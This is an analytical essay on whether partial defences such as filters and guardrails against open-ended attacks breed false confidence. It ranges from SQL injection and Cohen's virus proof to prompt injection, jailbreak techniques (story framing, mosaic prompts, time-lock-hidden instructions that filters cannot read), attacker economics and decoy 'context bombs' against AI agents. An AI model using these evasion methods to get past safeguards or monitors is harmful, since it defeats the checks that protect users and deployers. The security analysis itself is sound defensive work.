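# Whether partial defences against open-ended attacks create false confidence

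## Which attacks can be fixed, and which can only be made rarer?

People who defend computer systems can sometimes change a system's design so that a whole kind of attack stops working. Where they cannot, or have not yet done so, they add something that makes the attack succeed less often, such as a filter, a detector or, for an AI system, extra training. Spam filters, antivirus programs and most of the protections around AI chatbots work this way.

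Partial defences of this sort stop many attacks, but a common worry is that they also do some harm by leading the people they protect to think the problem has gone away. A company that trusts its filter may connect the system to more valuable things and put off fixing the underlying flaw. This worry is older than AI, but it applies particularly to AI because nobody yet has a design that removes some of the most common attacks on AI systems.

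### One login form, two defences

Take a website with a login form. Behind the form sits a database, and the site sends it queries in SQL, the standard language for the purpose. A careless programmer builds each query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a template:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '[name]' AND password = '[password]'
```

A visitor who types `tom` and `swordfish` produces a harmless query. A visitor who types `tom` and then, as the password, `' OR '1'='1` produces this one:

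```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'tom' AND password = '' OR '1'='1'
```

In this attack, called SQL injection, the apostrophe closes the quotation early, so the rest of the "password" becomes part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, and 1 always equals 1, so the condition is true for every row and the database returns every user. If the site treats any returned row as a successful login, it logs the visitor in.

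The pasting is the weakness. MITRE's *About CWE*, which describes a public catalogue of software flaws, defines a weakness as a condition in a component that can, in some circumstances, help introduce vulnerabilities. An attack class is the set of all attacks that exploit the same weakness.

Suppose the site's owner first tries a blocklist that rejects any input containing `' OR '1'='1`. The attacker writes `'2'='2` instead, and when the owner blocks that too, moves on to 3. There are infinitely many true equations, so no finite list can cover them. A broader rule might block any apostrophe followed by OR and an equals sign. The attacker can then drop the equation and type `tom' -- ` as the name. In most databases the two hyphens start a comment, so the database skips the password check. Banning apostrophes outright would stop this, but it would also stop anyone named O'Brien from logging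 in with their name. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), a joint alert from the US agencies CISA and the FBI, calls the cleaning of input “brittle, difficult to enforce at scale” and warns that attackers frequently get round it.

An attack class is unbounded when attackers can always make a new working variant. A blocklist is a partial mitigation for such attacks because it makes them succeed less often or require more resources, but leaves the weakness in place. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the resulting *residual risk* as the “portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied”.

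The other defence is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance with placeholders, and the visitor's text travels to the database separately, as a value to fill in:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

(A real site would also store its passwords in scrambled form, which the example leaves out.) The visitor can no longer alter the command. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that advises web developers, gives the example input `tom' or '1'='1`. With a parameterised query, the database searches for a user whose name is that entire string. An attacker can still write endless variants, but none of them changes the command. A structural fix is a design change like this one, which makes a whole class of attack impossible when developers apply it correctly.

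Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection only when developers apply them correctly. Some parts of a query, such as table names, column names and the sort order, cannot be parameters. For those, OWASP recommends redesigning the query or accepting only values from a fixed list. Developers also have to use parameterised queries in the first place. MySQL has offered them since 2004, yet CISA and the FBI issued their alert twenty years later, after attackers used SQL injection in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked SQL injection second, up from third the year before.

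### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the missing boundary

A language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, by repeatedly predicting a likely next token (a word or part of a word). A company that builds a product on a language model puts its instructions in the prompt, along with the material the model will work on. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in that material, which may be an e-mail, a web page or a document, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction.

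In the standard illustration of prompt injection, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. Attackers have done more than this, extracting the hidden instructions behind Microsoft's new Bing search engine and stealing secrets through Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

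In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, gives some examples. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bioweapon might put the same details in a story, or might accept a forbidden request drawn in text characters or shown on a billboard in a photograph. The essay calls all of these prompt injection, but jailbreaks and prompt injection are better treated separately, because the attackers are different people and a fix for one would not fix the other.

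The recruiter example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, wrote it because many security professionals with a background in websites were assuming that the two kinds of injection are alike. A database engine carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. Because the engine handles the two differently, a designer can enforce the difference by using parameterised queries. Some ARM processors do something comparable by tagging each region of memory with its purpose. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It receives the company's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them.

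Developers have tried detecting injected text, training models to prioritise the real instructions, and marking which parts of the prompt are data. David C thinks all three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one, and that a better comparison is the "confused deputy", an old name for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and says the people who deploy one should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, mostly by limiting what the system can do.

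This argument rests on how current models work, and the NCSC article concludes only that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated as SQL injection can be. It leaves open whether someone could build a model with separate channels for instructions and data. Within days of the attack getting its name, the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, asked model providers for a clean separation between instructions and user input. He wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat this attack reliably. Nearly four years later, Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel was still calling it an "unresolved problem". According to the essay on Schneier's site, nobody knows whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel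 can be immune.

The NCSC's history of SQL injection is a little more optimistic than the record. David C describes SQL injection as now rare in websites after a decade of breaches, which is hard to reconcile with its second place in MITRE's ranking, unless old websites have improved while new products keep repeating the mistake. The comparison with prompt injection still holds, because developers who ship products vulnerable to SQL injection are neglecting a fix that has no equivalent for prompt injection.

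Even a perfect separation between instructions and data would not prevent jailbreaks, because the person writing a jailbreak is the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Jailbreaks are possible because the model can still produce the forbidden material, and only its training or a guardrail (a separate filter on what goes in or comes out) prevents it from doing so.

### Three meanings of “unbounded”

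People who call these attacks endless may mean that attackers can always find another rewording, that nobody knows a structural fix, or that a mathematical proof rules out a perfect filter. These three claims are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions.

The fact that an attack can be reworded endlessly doesn't show whether it can be fixed. SQL injection had endless variants, and one design change stopped all of them. Endless rewording is a reason to distrust lists of bad phrases and, to a lesser degree, filters trained on past attacks. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack, and Willison pointed out that anyone who can construct a sentence in any human language is a potential attacker.

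If an attack has no known structural fix, someone could still invent one next year. But the current lack of a fix is probably what matters most to somebody deciding what to deploy now, since they can only install what exists.

Further research cannot overturn a proof that no perfect filter exists, but such a proof holds only under its stated assumptions. It also applies only to programs that inspect something and sort it into good and bad, so it doesn't cover designs that never need to sort. The oldest case is computer viruses, and the proof is short enough to follow in full.

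### Cohen's proof about viruses

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as any program that spreads by altering other programs to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. Fred Cohen had completed a first virus in 1983 after eight hours' work, and in each of five trials on a Unix machine it gave the attacker full control of the system in under an hour. Cohen argued by contradiction that no program can detect every virus.

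1. Suppose a perfect detector exists, and call it D. Given any program, D always finishes, and it returns “true” if the program is a virus and “false” if it is not.
2. D is itself a program, so an attacker can put a copy of it inside another one. Let the attacker write a program CV (for “contradictory virus”) that begins by running D on CV's own code.
3. CV then behaves so as to make the answer wrong. If D returns “true”, CV infects nothing and carries on. If D returns “false”, CV infects another program.
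4. Suppose D returns “true”. CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus, and D has made a mistake.
5. Suppose D returns “false”. CV infects a program, so it is a virus, and D has made a mistake again.
6. D has no other answer to give. The perfect detector assumed in step 1 cannot exist.

Alan Turing had used the same trick half a century earlier to show that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop.

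Cohen showed that every detector gets some program wrong. He also stated that any particular virus can be caught by some particular scheme, so no virus gets past every detector. His sample virus marks each infected file with the first line 1234567, so a check for that line catches it. An attacker who knows about the check can change the mark to 123456. The defender can then check for that too, and the exchange can continue without end.

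Cohen's proof also allows for detectors that make only one kind of error. It rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A detector that returns “true” for CV raises a false alarm, because CV then infects nothing, but many users would tolerate that. At the extreme, a detector that rejects every program never misses a virus.

### What the proofs about language models establish

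In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to language models. They use “censorship” to mean any screening of a model's inputs or outputs. They begin with Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of Turing's result: no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Models write programs, so no filter can correctly classify every program a model might write as harmful or harmless. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and can only handle inputs and outputs up to a certain length.

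So they offer another proof, to which those limits don't apply. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, such as shifting each letter three places so that "attack" becomes "dwwdfn". It also assumes that the filter must treat a coded text as forbidden whenever the original is forbidden and the user can decode it. Given any forbidden text, say a recipe for a poison, and any permitted one, say a weather report, some reversible code turns the first into the second. The filter can't determine which codes the user can undo, so to be safe it must block the weather report and, for the same reason, every other permitted text. Under these assumptions, a filter therefore blocks everything or nothing.

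The proof depends heavily on that arbitrary code. A user who wanted the poison recipe disguised as one specific weather report would have to set up the code before seeing either text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually do not know in advance which outputs will pass, and would fall back on a general method such as encryption, whose results look like gibberish. They also accept that the proof does not cover a filter that examines the prompt and the output together. The theorem holds for a filter that sees only the output and must allow for every possible code, but real filters face looser requirements.

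Their other attack, the “mosaic prompt”, needs no codes. The user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then assembles them. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that are each unremarkable, so a filter that checks one answer at a time has no harmful answer to block. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, which limits who can carry out the attack.

A filter can block encrypted text that looks like gibberish, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how to disguise an encrypted message as an ordinary prompt. Software that generates text chooses each word partly at random, and someone who controls the random numbers can replace them with an encrypted message. A well-encrypted message is indistinguishable from random numbers, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. A program that has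 the text generator can work backwards from the words to the message.

What stops the filter from doing the same and decrypting it? Here Ball and colleagues use a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set and slow to solve. The setter picks two large primes *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, picks a random number *r*, and uses as the key

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which means squaring *r* over and over, *t* times, and keeping only the remainder on division by *n* each time. Anyone who knows *p* and *q* has a shortcut: reduce the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and raise *r* to that much smaller power. With the toy values *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the slow route takes ten squarings and ends at 16, and the shortcut computes 2^24 mod 55, which is also 16. The shortcut's exponent stays below 40 even if *t* is a billion. Everybody else,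 on the standard cryptographic assumption, has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers do not help. The attacker sets *t* so that the language model has time to finish and the filter does not.

The main theorem of Ball and colleagues says that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of malicious prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the malicious prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter is much weaker than the model. It also uses a model built for the purpose, which looks for hidden puzzles in its input, solves them and carries out what it finds. Two further theorems cover stronger filters, but they require a model that shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use. Another covers filters on outputs, even filters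 slower than the model, but its definition of "harmful" has a hidden puzzle built in.

Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses tend to turn up in practice. They cite the 2016 attack on contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, in which a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical cost over 60 million dollars. That is a reasonable reply, but their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe is broader than a theorem about specially built models can support. The theorem does rule out a prompt filter that takes little compute and works for whatever model a customer puts behind it. Finding out whether a given filter works well on a given model requires testing.

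Two proofs from 2026 deal with prompt injection directly. *The Defense Trilemma* concerns wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Suppose that a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. If it leaves unchanged a series of safe prompts that get closer and closer to the edge of the safe region, then by continuity it must also leave unchanged the prompt at the edge, which is no longer safe. That prompt would do little damage, and proving that a whole region of unsafe prompts survives requires an extra assumption about how steeply danger rises beyond the edge. The theorem does not apply to a filter that switches abruptly to a refusal at some threshold, because such a filter can treat similar prompts very differently.

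*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that whether an AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as sending mail) should do something often depends on facts it cannot check. For example, a message might quote the user as having approved a payment. The agent should pay if the quotation is genuine but not if an attacker forged it. Because the text is the same in both cases, a fixed policy either pays the forger or refuses the real user. The paper states that its theorem does not establish that such indistinguishable cases always exist. That depends on what the agent can verify, so a company can remove this particular ambiguity by requiring payment approvals to arrive over a separate, authenticated channel.

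### What the proofs leave open

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) combines results of this kind into one statement. A filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always correctly determine, in finite time, whether a text breaks it. A rule against a list of phrases is decidable, but a rule against text containing any program that would ever do harm is not. Every filter for an undecidable rule errs on infinitely many texts.

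"Infinitely many" is less serious than it sounds because, as Amer and colleagues point out, the theorem concerns the number of texts and sets no minimum on the average error. For any pattern of ordinary use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted texts as rarely as one likes, although the proof does not show how to build it. If outputs have a maximum length, as real ones do, the forbidden texts form a finite set, so an exact filter exists in principle.

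Attackers, however, do not draw their texts from ordinary use. If a share α of uses comes from an attacker, the attacker has a chance σ of getting something forbidden past the filter, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however low the filter's average error. The values of α, σ and λ cannot be obtained from theorems.

They also give little information about the size of λ, which is where a defender has the most room to improve. Amer and colleagues contrast a filter, which judges a program's text before it runs, with a monitor, which watches the program's actions and can stop each one. No filter can determine from the text of every program whether it will ever delete a file. A monitor that sees every action before it happens can refuse all deletions without error. This works only if the defender can name the harmful actions and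 the monitor sees all of them. If the harm lies in the meaning of a message that the program sends, the monitor has to judge text, as a filter does.

Cohen had reached a similar conclusion in 1987. The paper that proves perfect detection impossible also shows that a virus cannot leave a partition that shares nothing with its neighbours, and that a system whose only function is to display files cannot be infected. Cohen called full isolation unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work, but milder restrictions are routine. OWASP tells developers to give each database account only the access it needs, so that an attacker who gets through a page that only reads a table cannot delete it. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls for language models for the same reason. Evans (2017) likewise writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility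 of a perfect solution does not make the problem hopeless.

### The false-confidence argument

An open weakness is therefore not an argument against a partial defence. The claim that such a defence does more harm than good depends on four premises.

1. The weakness stays open after the defence is in place.
2. The people who rely on the defence believe that the weakness is closed, or nearly so.
3. That belief changes their decisions about what to deploy, what to permit or what to leave unfixed.
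4. The change costs more than the defence saves.

A company whose AI assistant reads incoming e-mail might buy a guardrail against prompt injection and then feel safe enough to let the assistant make payments as well.

The claim that the weakness stays open is the best supported of the four. A partial mitigation by definition leaves the weakness in place, and prompt injection has no structural fix available for models in general. SQL injection does have one, parameterised queries, so the argument no longer applies to a website that has adopted them, at least for the queries it has converted.

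The premise about belief requires a gap between what people think and what is true. If the vendor tells the company that one attack in ten gets through, and the company believes exactly that, there is no false confidence, however weak the guardrail is. The evidence for a gap so far is the impressions of people who know the field, not a measurement of how common it is. David C found security professionals treating prompt injection as a relative of SQL injection, which would suggest to them that it can be completely prevented, and he warned buyers about products that claim to “stop” it. *The Defense Trilemma* similarly criticises most research on defences for implicitly assuming that a complete defence is possible.

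For the argument to hold, a mistaken belief must also change a decision. If the company would have added payments even without the guardrail, its confidence is misplaced, but the guardrail is pure gain.

The last premise depends on arithmetic that people who make the argument tend to skip. Suppose the guardrail cuts the share of attacks that succeed to a tenth of what it was. The company's expected losses will then rise only if its exposure, meaning the number of attacks multiplied by the damage each success does, grows more than tenfold. Moving from reading e-mail to paying invoices could increase exposure that much, but adding a second mailbox could not. The payments feature is also worth something to the company, which might have knowingly accepted the extra risk. Only the part of the expected loss that the company would have refused to risk, had it known the true success rate, should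 be attributed to false confidence.

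## How much is a defence worth if it stops 99 per cent of attacks?

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison writes that guardrail products almost always come with a confident claim to catch "95% of attacks" or something similar. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, repeated his view that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because if an attack has a 1% chance of getting through, an adversary will find it.

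The usual reply is that no security measure is perfect, so a mitigation that works 99% of the time is still worth having. *The Iterated Weakest Link*, an economics paper on security spending, goes further and raises the possibility that letting some attacks succeed is rational, since a defender has to pay for protection against each threat.

Willison (2025) answered the reply in a post that June, arguing that a site that uses parameterised queries is 100% protected against SQL injection. A programmer may apply them wrongly somewhere, but correcting the mistake once someone reports it restores full protection. If parameterised queries stopped only 99% of attacks, he argues, nothing people do online with relational databases would be safe.

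Willison is right to want a complete fix where one exists, but prompt injection doesn't have one yet. A company with an e-mail assistant therefore has to choose between a filter, no filter and a less capable assistant. Willison recommends the less capable assistant. His "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. He thinks the only reliable way to prevent this kind of data theft is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. Removing it stops the assistant from leaking data, but also from replying to e-mail.

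Willison was commenting on an article in *The Economist* that compared AI developers unfavourably with Victorian engineers, who built in spare strength because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison mostly agreed with this as advice about software built on language models, but not about security. Bad iron turns up at random, so a bridge with one weak girder in a hundred will probably stand, but an attacker deliberately looks for the weak point. How much that matters depends on how many times the attacker can try and what a success is worth.

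### Many tries at one target, or one try at many

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.99, and the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^*n*.

For 100 attempts this is about 63%, and for 459 it reaches 99%. The same formula gives the figures for better and worse defences:

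| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a defence cuts an attempt's chance of success to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance of getting through. At 0.1% per attempt, it takes 4,603 attempts to have a 99% chance of at least one success. That is a real obstacle if each attempt takes an afternoon, but it hardly matters if a script sends them.

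Now suppose that an attacker makes one attempt on each of a million targets. About 10,000 attempts succeed. If every attempt would have worked without the defence, the defence has saved about 990,000 targets.

Willison and his critics can therefore both be right about the same filter. It only delays a persistent attacker who needs to succeed just once to steal a single secret, but it stops nearly all attacks on a million mailboxes, where the defender cares how many succeed.

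### When attempts are not independent

The calculation for a single target assumes that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. Real attempts may not be independent. If a filter always gives the same result for the same text, resending a blocked text never works, so only new texts count as attempts. The same 1% success rate could also arise because one target in a hundred is misconfigured and every attack on it succeeds, while the other 99 targets resist every attack. A hundred attempts on a randomly chosen target would then still have only a 1% chance of producing a success.

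Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. In one experiment in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, fewer than 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks on an e-mail assistant worked, but attacks that a search procedure then tailored to the assistant worked almost every time. The success rate of fixed attacks therefore doesn't predict how likely an attacker who adapts is to succeed on the hundredth attempt.

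Repeated attempts don't always succeed, though. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to e-mail an AI assistant and make it reveal a secret. Willison recounts in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that 6,000 attempts failed. If each attempt had had an independent 1% chance of success, about 60 would have succeeded. On the same assumption of independence, 6,000 failures suggest that the success rate for these attackers was below about 1 in 2,000. But they were volunteers attacking a test system, and many of them may have tried the same few ideas, so the result is weaker evidence about a determined professional.

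A defence can be worth much less than its percentage suggests if attackers can reuse a successful attack. Suppose a million companies run the same guardrail, which stops 99 per cent of attacks, and any text that gets past one copy gets past them all. An attacker who buys a copy and tests texts in private needs about 100 attempts on average to find one that works, and can then use it against every company. If the copies failed independently, and each company were attacked once, the guardrail would prevent about 990,000 break-ins. The damage from a reusable text depends on how quickly the vendor notices and blocks it, and how quickly the attacker finds another.

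Failed attempts can help the defender, if somebody is watching. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker locked out for good. On any attempt the attacker succeeds with probability 1% and gets locked out with probability 9.9% (10% of the 99% that fail). Otherwise they try again. Only success or a lockout ends the contest, so the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9%,

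however many attempts they are willing to make. Without the lockout it would approach 100%. The lockout has to last, however. An attacker who can return from a new e-mail address after each failure is back to unlimited tries. In Irarrázaval's challenge the sheer volume of incoming mail led Google to suspend an account, which at least shows that thousands of attempts can be hard to hide.

### The attacker's break-even point

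Attackers who are in it for money will stop when trying costs more than it brings in. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *G* when it succeeds, it pays on average when

*p* × *G* > *c*.

If an attack has a 50% chance of success, it is worth trying only when the gain from success is more than twice the cost of the attempt. A defence that stops 99% of the attacks that would have worked cuts that chance to 0.5%, so the gain has to be more than 200 times the cost.

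Suppose a successful attack gains the attacker 50 times the cost of an attempt. Without the defence, each attempt returns 25 times its cost on average. With it, each attempt returns a quarter of its cost, so a sensible attacker gives up and the defence stops all of the attacks rather than 99% of them.

An attacker who gains 1,000 times the cost of an attempt from each success will carry on, because each attempt still returns five times its cost on average. If that attacker wants one particular prize and nobody interferes, success takes 200 attempts on average. The attacker then makes a profit of 800 times the cost of an attempt, and the defender loses as much as before, but later.

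The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley used this kind of reasoning in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) to criticise the traditional rule that a defender must block every attack. Herley considered the rule appropriate where security has to be extremely reliable, but "entirely inappropriate" to the financially motivated crime that most internet users face. Those criminals have limited gains and real costs, and their methods must work at scale.

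### Weak targets that nobody attacks

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why so many careless people come to no harm. It cites a survey in which 90% of people shared passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5%. If attackers always found the weakest point, far more people should have been victims.

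Their answer is that a mass attacker has to make a profit across everyone attacked, including all those on whom the attack fails. They write the attacker's expected profit from trying one method on *N* people as

(1 − *s*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*G*ₙ) − *C*(*N*).

Each *p* is the chance that a particular person falls for the attack, and each *G* is what the attacker would gain from that person. The sum runs over all *N* people, *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking them, and *s* is the chance that somebody else, such as the victim's bank, stops the fraud afterwards.

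A dog's name is a weak bank password, but an attacker doesn't know which customers use one. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as a banking password, that software can discover the dog's name for 1%, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. Multiplied together, these give one account per million people attacked. If that account holds $100 and a hundred criminals try the same attack, they share the proceeds, so each can expect $1 from attacking a million people.

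Careless users are therefore safe as long as most other people are careful enough to make the attack a waste of time. They are also safe if everyone is careless in a different way, which led Florêncio and Herley to conclude that diversity matters more than strength. This isn't reassuring for users of AI systems, because companies that build on the same model and buy the same guardrail will tend to share weaknesses, and an attack on one is more likely to work on the rest.

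The dog's-name percentages are assumptions chosen to illustrate the model, and Florêncio and Herley had no access to any criminal's accounts. They also exclude attackers who want a particular victim or something other than money. Such an attacker picks the method with the best ratio of success to cost against that victim, so the weakest point matters again.

Evidence that real attackers move on when they meet a defence is weaker. Ransbotham and Mitra, in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, studied over 400 million intrusion alerts from 2006 and 2007. They argue that announcing a software flaw publicly straight away makes security firms hurry to block it. Attackers tried flaws announced this way on slightly more companies but made about 3.6% fewer attempts overall. Ransbotham and Mitra conjecture that attackers may have been probing widely and leaving wherever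 they found the flaw blocked, but the effect is small.

### Do cheap AI attackers change the sums?

Florêncio and Herley's argument holds only if giving each target individual attention takes a lot of work. They discuss criminals who steal Facebook passwords hoping to get into bank accounts, and call it "clearly impractical" to read through a thousand Facebook accounts for clues to each owner's bank username. They suppose that 1% of the owners use the same password at their bank and that software can work out the bank username for 1% of owners. The criminal then has a one-in-ten chance of getting into one bank account from all thousand Facebook accounts.

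A language model can now reasonably be given the job of reading through a thousand accounts. Suppose it could work out the username for 20% of the owners, at ten cents per account read. For $100, the criminal would expect to get into two bank accounts instead of a tenth of one. The true figures might be quite different, but it no longer seems safe to assume that nobody will bother to look.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argued that attackers who put effort into each victim must pick people worth much more than average, and must be able to identify them. AI should weaken both constraints, because it reduces the effort each victim takes and can also do the searching. People and companies of middling value, who used to be safe because they weren't worth an expert's time, have the most to lose.

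A defence that hasn't got any worse can also stop deterring attackers if attempts become cheaper. The attacker whose gain was 50 times the cost of an attempt gave up when the chance of success fell to 0.5%. If attempts become ten times cheaper, the same gain is 500 times the cost, well above the break-even point of 200, so the attacker comes back.

Anthropic has tested the economics on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* describes how Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5 against 2,849 recent contracts for about $3,476, or $1.22 each. The model found two previously unknown flaws, worth about $3,694 in simulation. The search found nothing in more than 99.9% of the contracts and still made a profit of roughly $218. If searching each contract had cost half as much, the profit would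 have been nearly $2,000.

Some of the old obstacles remain. Cheap attacks attract competitors, and if two equally fast criminals had scanned those contracts, each could have expected half the proceeds, about $1,850, and would have lost money. Banks can also still stop a fraudulent transfer after a password has leaked, whether a person or a program stole it. Florêncio and Herley thought that improving this fraud detection might be a bank's best investment, because it protects careful and careless customers alike. That advice looks better now than in 2011, because it doesn't depend on attacks being tedious to carry out.

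### Context bombs: a defence measured by the attacker's bill

If the cost of an attack decides who attacks, a test of a defence should measure that cost. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, 2026) argues for this in tests of AI agents that attack or defend computer systems. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for cloud systems, did something similar in October 2026.

Tracebit's product relies on canaries, which are fake files or credentials that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so touching one raises an alarm. The company first added what it called context bombs, short strings of text meant to trigger an attacking model's safety training and make it refuse to continue.

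Tracebit's October study, *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, widened the term "context bomb" to cover nine kinds of trap. One draws the agent into cracking layers of real encryption, another sends it to a slow password-recovery service, and a third is a fake security report that labels the real targets as canaries. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, had already proposed wasting an AI attacker's effort by trapping it in loops.

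Tracebit gave seven models up to two hours in imitation company networks on Amazon's cloud service. The networks contained real vulnerabilities, and the baseline already had ordinary canaries. Tracebit says it runs each technique ten times per model, alongside a control without the technique. It divided the total bill for running the models, including runs that achieved nothing, by the number of objectives they reached.

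If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c* ÷ *p* on average. The attack is profitable only if the gain from a success exceeds this break-even point. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) gave the headline results as a fall in success of up to 91% and a 23-fold rise in the cost of a successful attack.

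The vulnerabilities were the same throughout, so this is a partial mitigation. Under the break-even condition, it would deter only attackers who expect to make less from a break-in than it costs them. Suppose a successful break-in used to cost $10 in model fees and now costs $230. A criminal who expects to make $100 from each victim will stop, but one who expects to sell a customer database for $50,000 has little reason to.

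The extra time may matter more to that second criminal than the extra money. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's model Astra spent nearly nine times as long on its runs and reached fewer than half as many objectives. A security team that has received an alarm can use those hours to shut the attacker out. Tracebit didn't measure how often a team would succeed, because its runs ended only when the agent compromised the network, gave up or ran out of time.

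The traps didn't slow every agent. Astra reached its objectives sooner with only the fake report in place than with no traps. Other models treated the report as real and stopped early, leaving real targets untouched. Tracebit also gave the agents the same prompt with and without the traps, so the 23-fold increase applies to attackers who haven't yet adapted. The study didn't test what would happen if an attacker read about context bombs and warned the agent to distrust convenient reports.

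### One guardrail in two companies

Suppose a shop and a law firm each buy a guardrail that stops 99% of prompt injections. The shop's assistant answers customers' e-mails, and the worst an attacker can make it do is issue a $20 voucher. Fraudsters don't care which shop they defraud, so they have little reason to make hundreds of attempts on this one. If they try each shop once, the guardrail cuts this shop's losses by 99%, or by more if the fraud stops being profitable.

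The law firm's assistant can read the files on a confidential merger. The attacker here is targeting this firm in particular, and the files may be worth millions. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can send 459 e-mails without anyone reacting has about a 99% chance of getting the files. The guardrail delays the attacker, which is useful mainly if the merger becomes public first.

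The shop's position gets much worse if thousands of shops use the same guardrail and one text gets past it at every shop. The law firm can improve its position by treating failed attacks as a warning. If each failure carries a 10% chance of a permanent lockout, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding drops to about 9%. Whether 9% is acceptable depends on the largest loss the firm could suffer. If the worst outcome is a $50,000 bill, the expected loss from such an attacker is $4,500, and the assistant may well be worth that. If a leak would close the firm, it should keep the merger files out of the assistant's reach.

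## Why were imperfect spam filters good enough?

E-mail lets strangers write to you, and spammers exploit this. Blocking all strangers would mean giving up much of what e-mail is for, so people installed filters, even though a spammer can always reword a message. The filters worked well against mass advertising but much less well against fraud aimed at a particular company, and this difference has little to do with the percentage of messages they caught.

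### How a filter scores a message

Early filters used hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described spending about six months on them. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the good mail. The last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more of the good mail.

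Graham then switched to a statistical filter, which learns from about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. Suppose a word appears 400 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail. Graham doubles the legitimate count to reduce the risk of blocking legitimate mail, so the word's spam probability is 400 ÷ (400 + 20), or about 95%.

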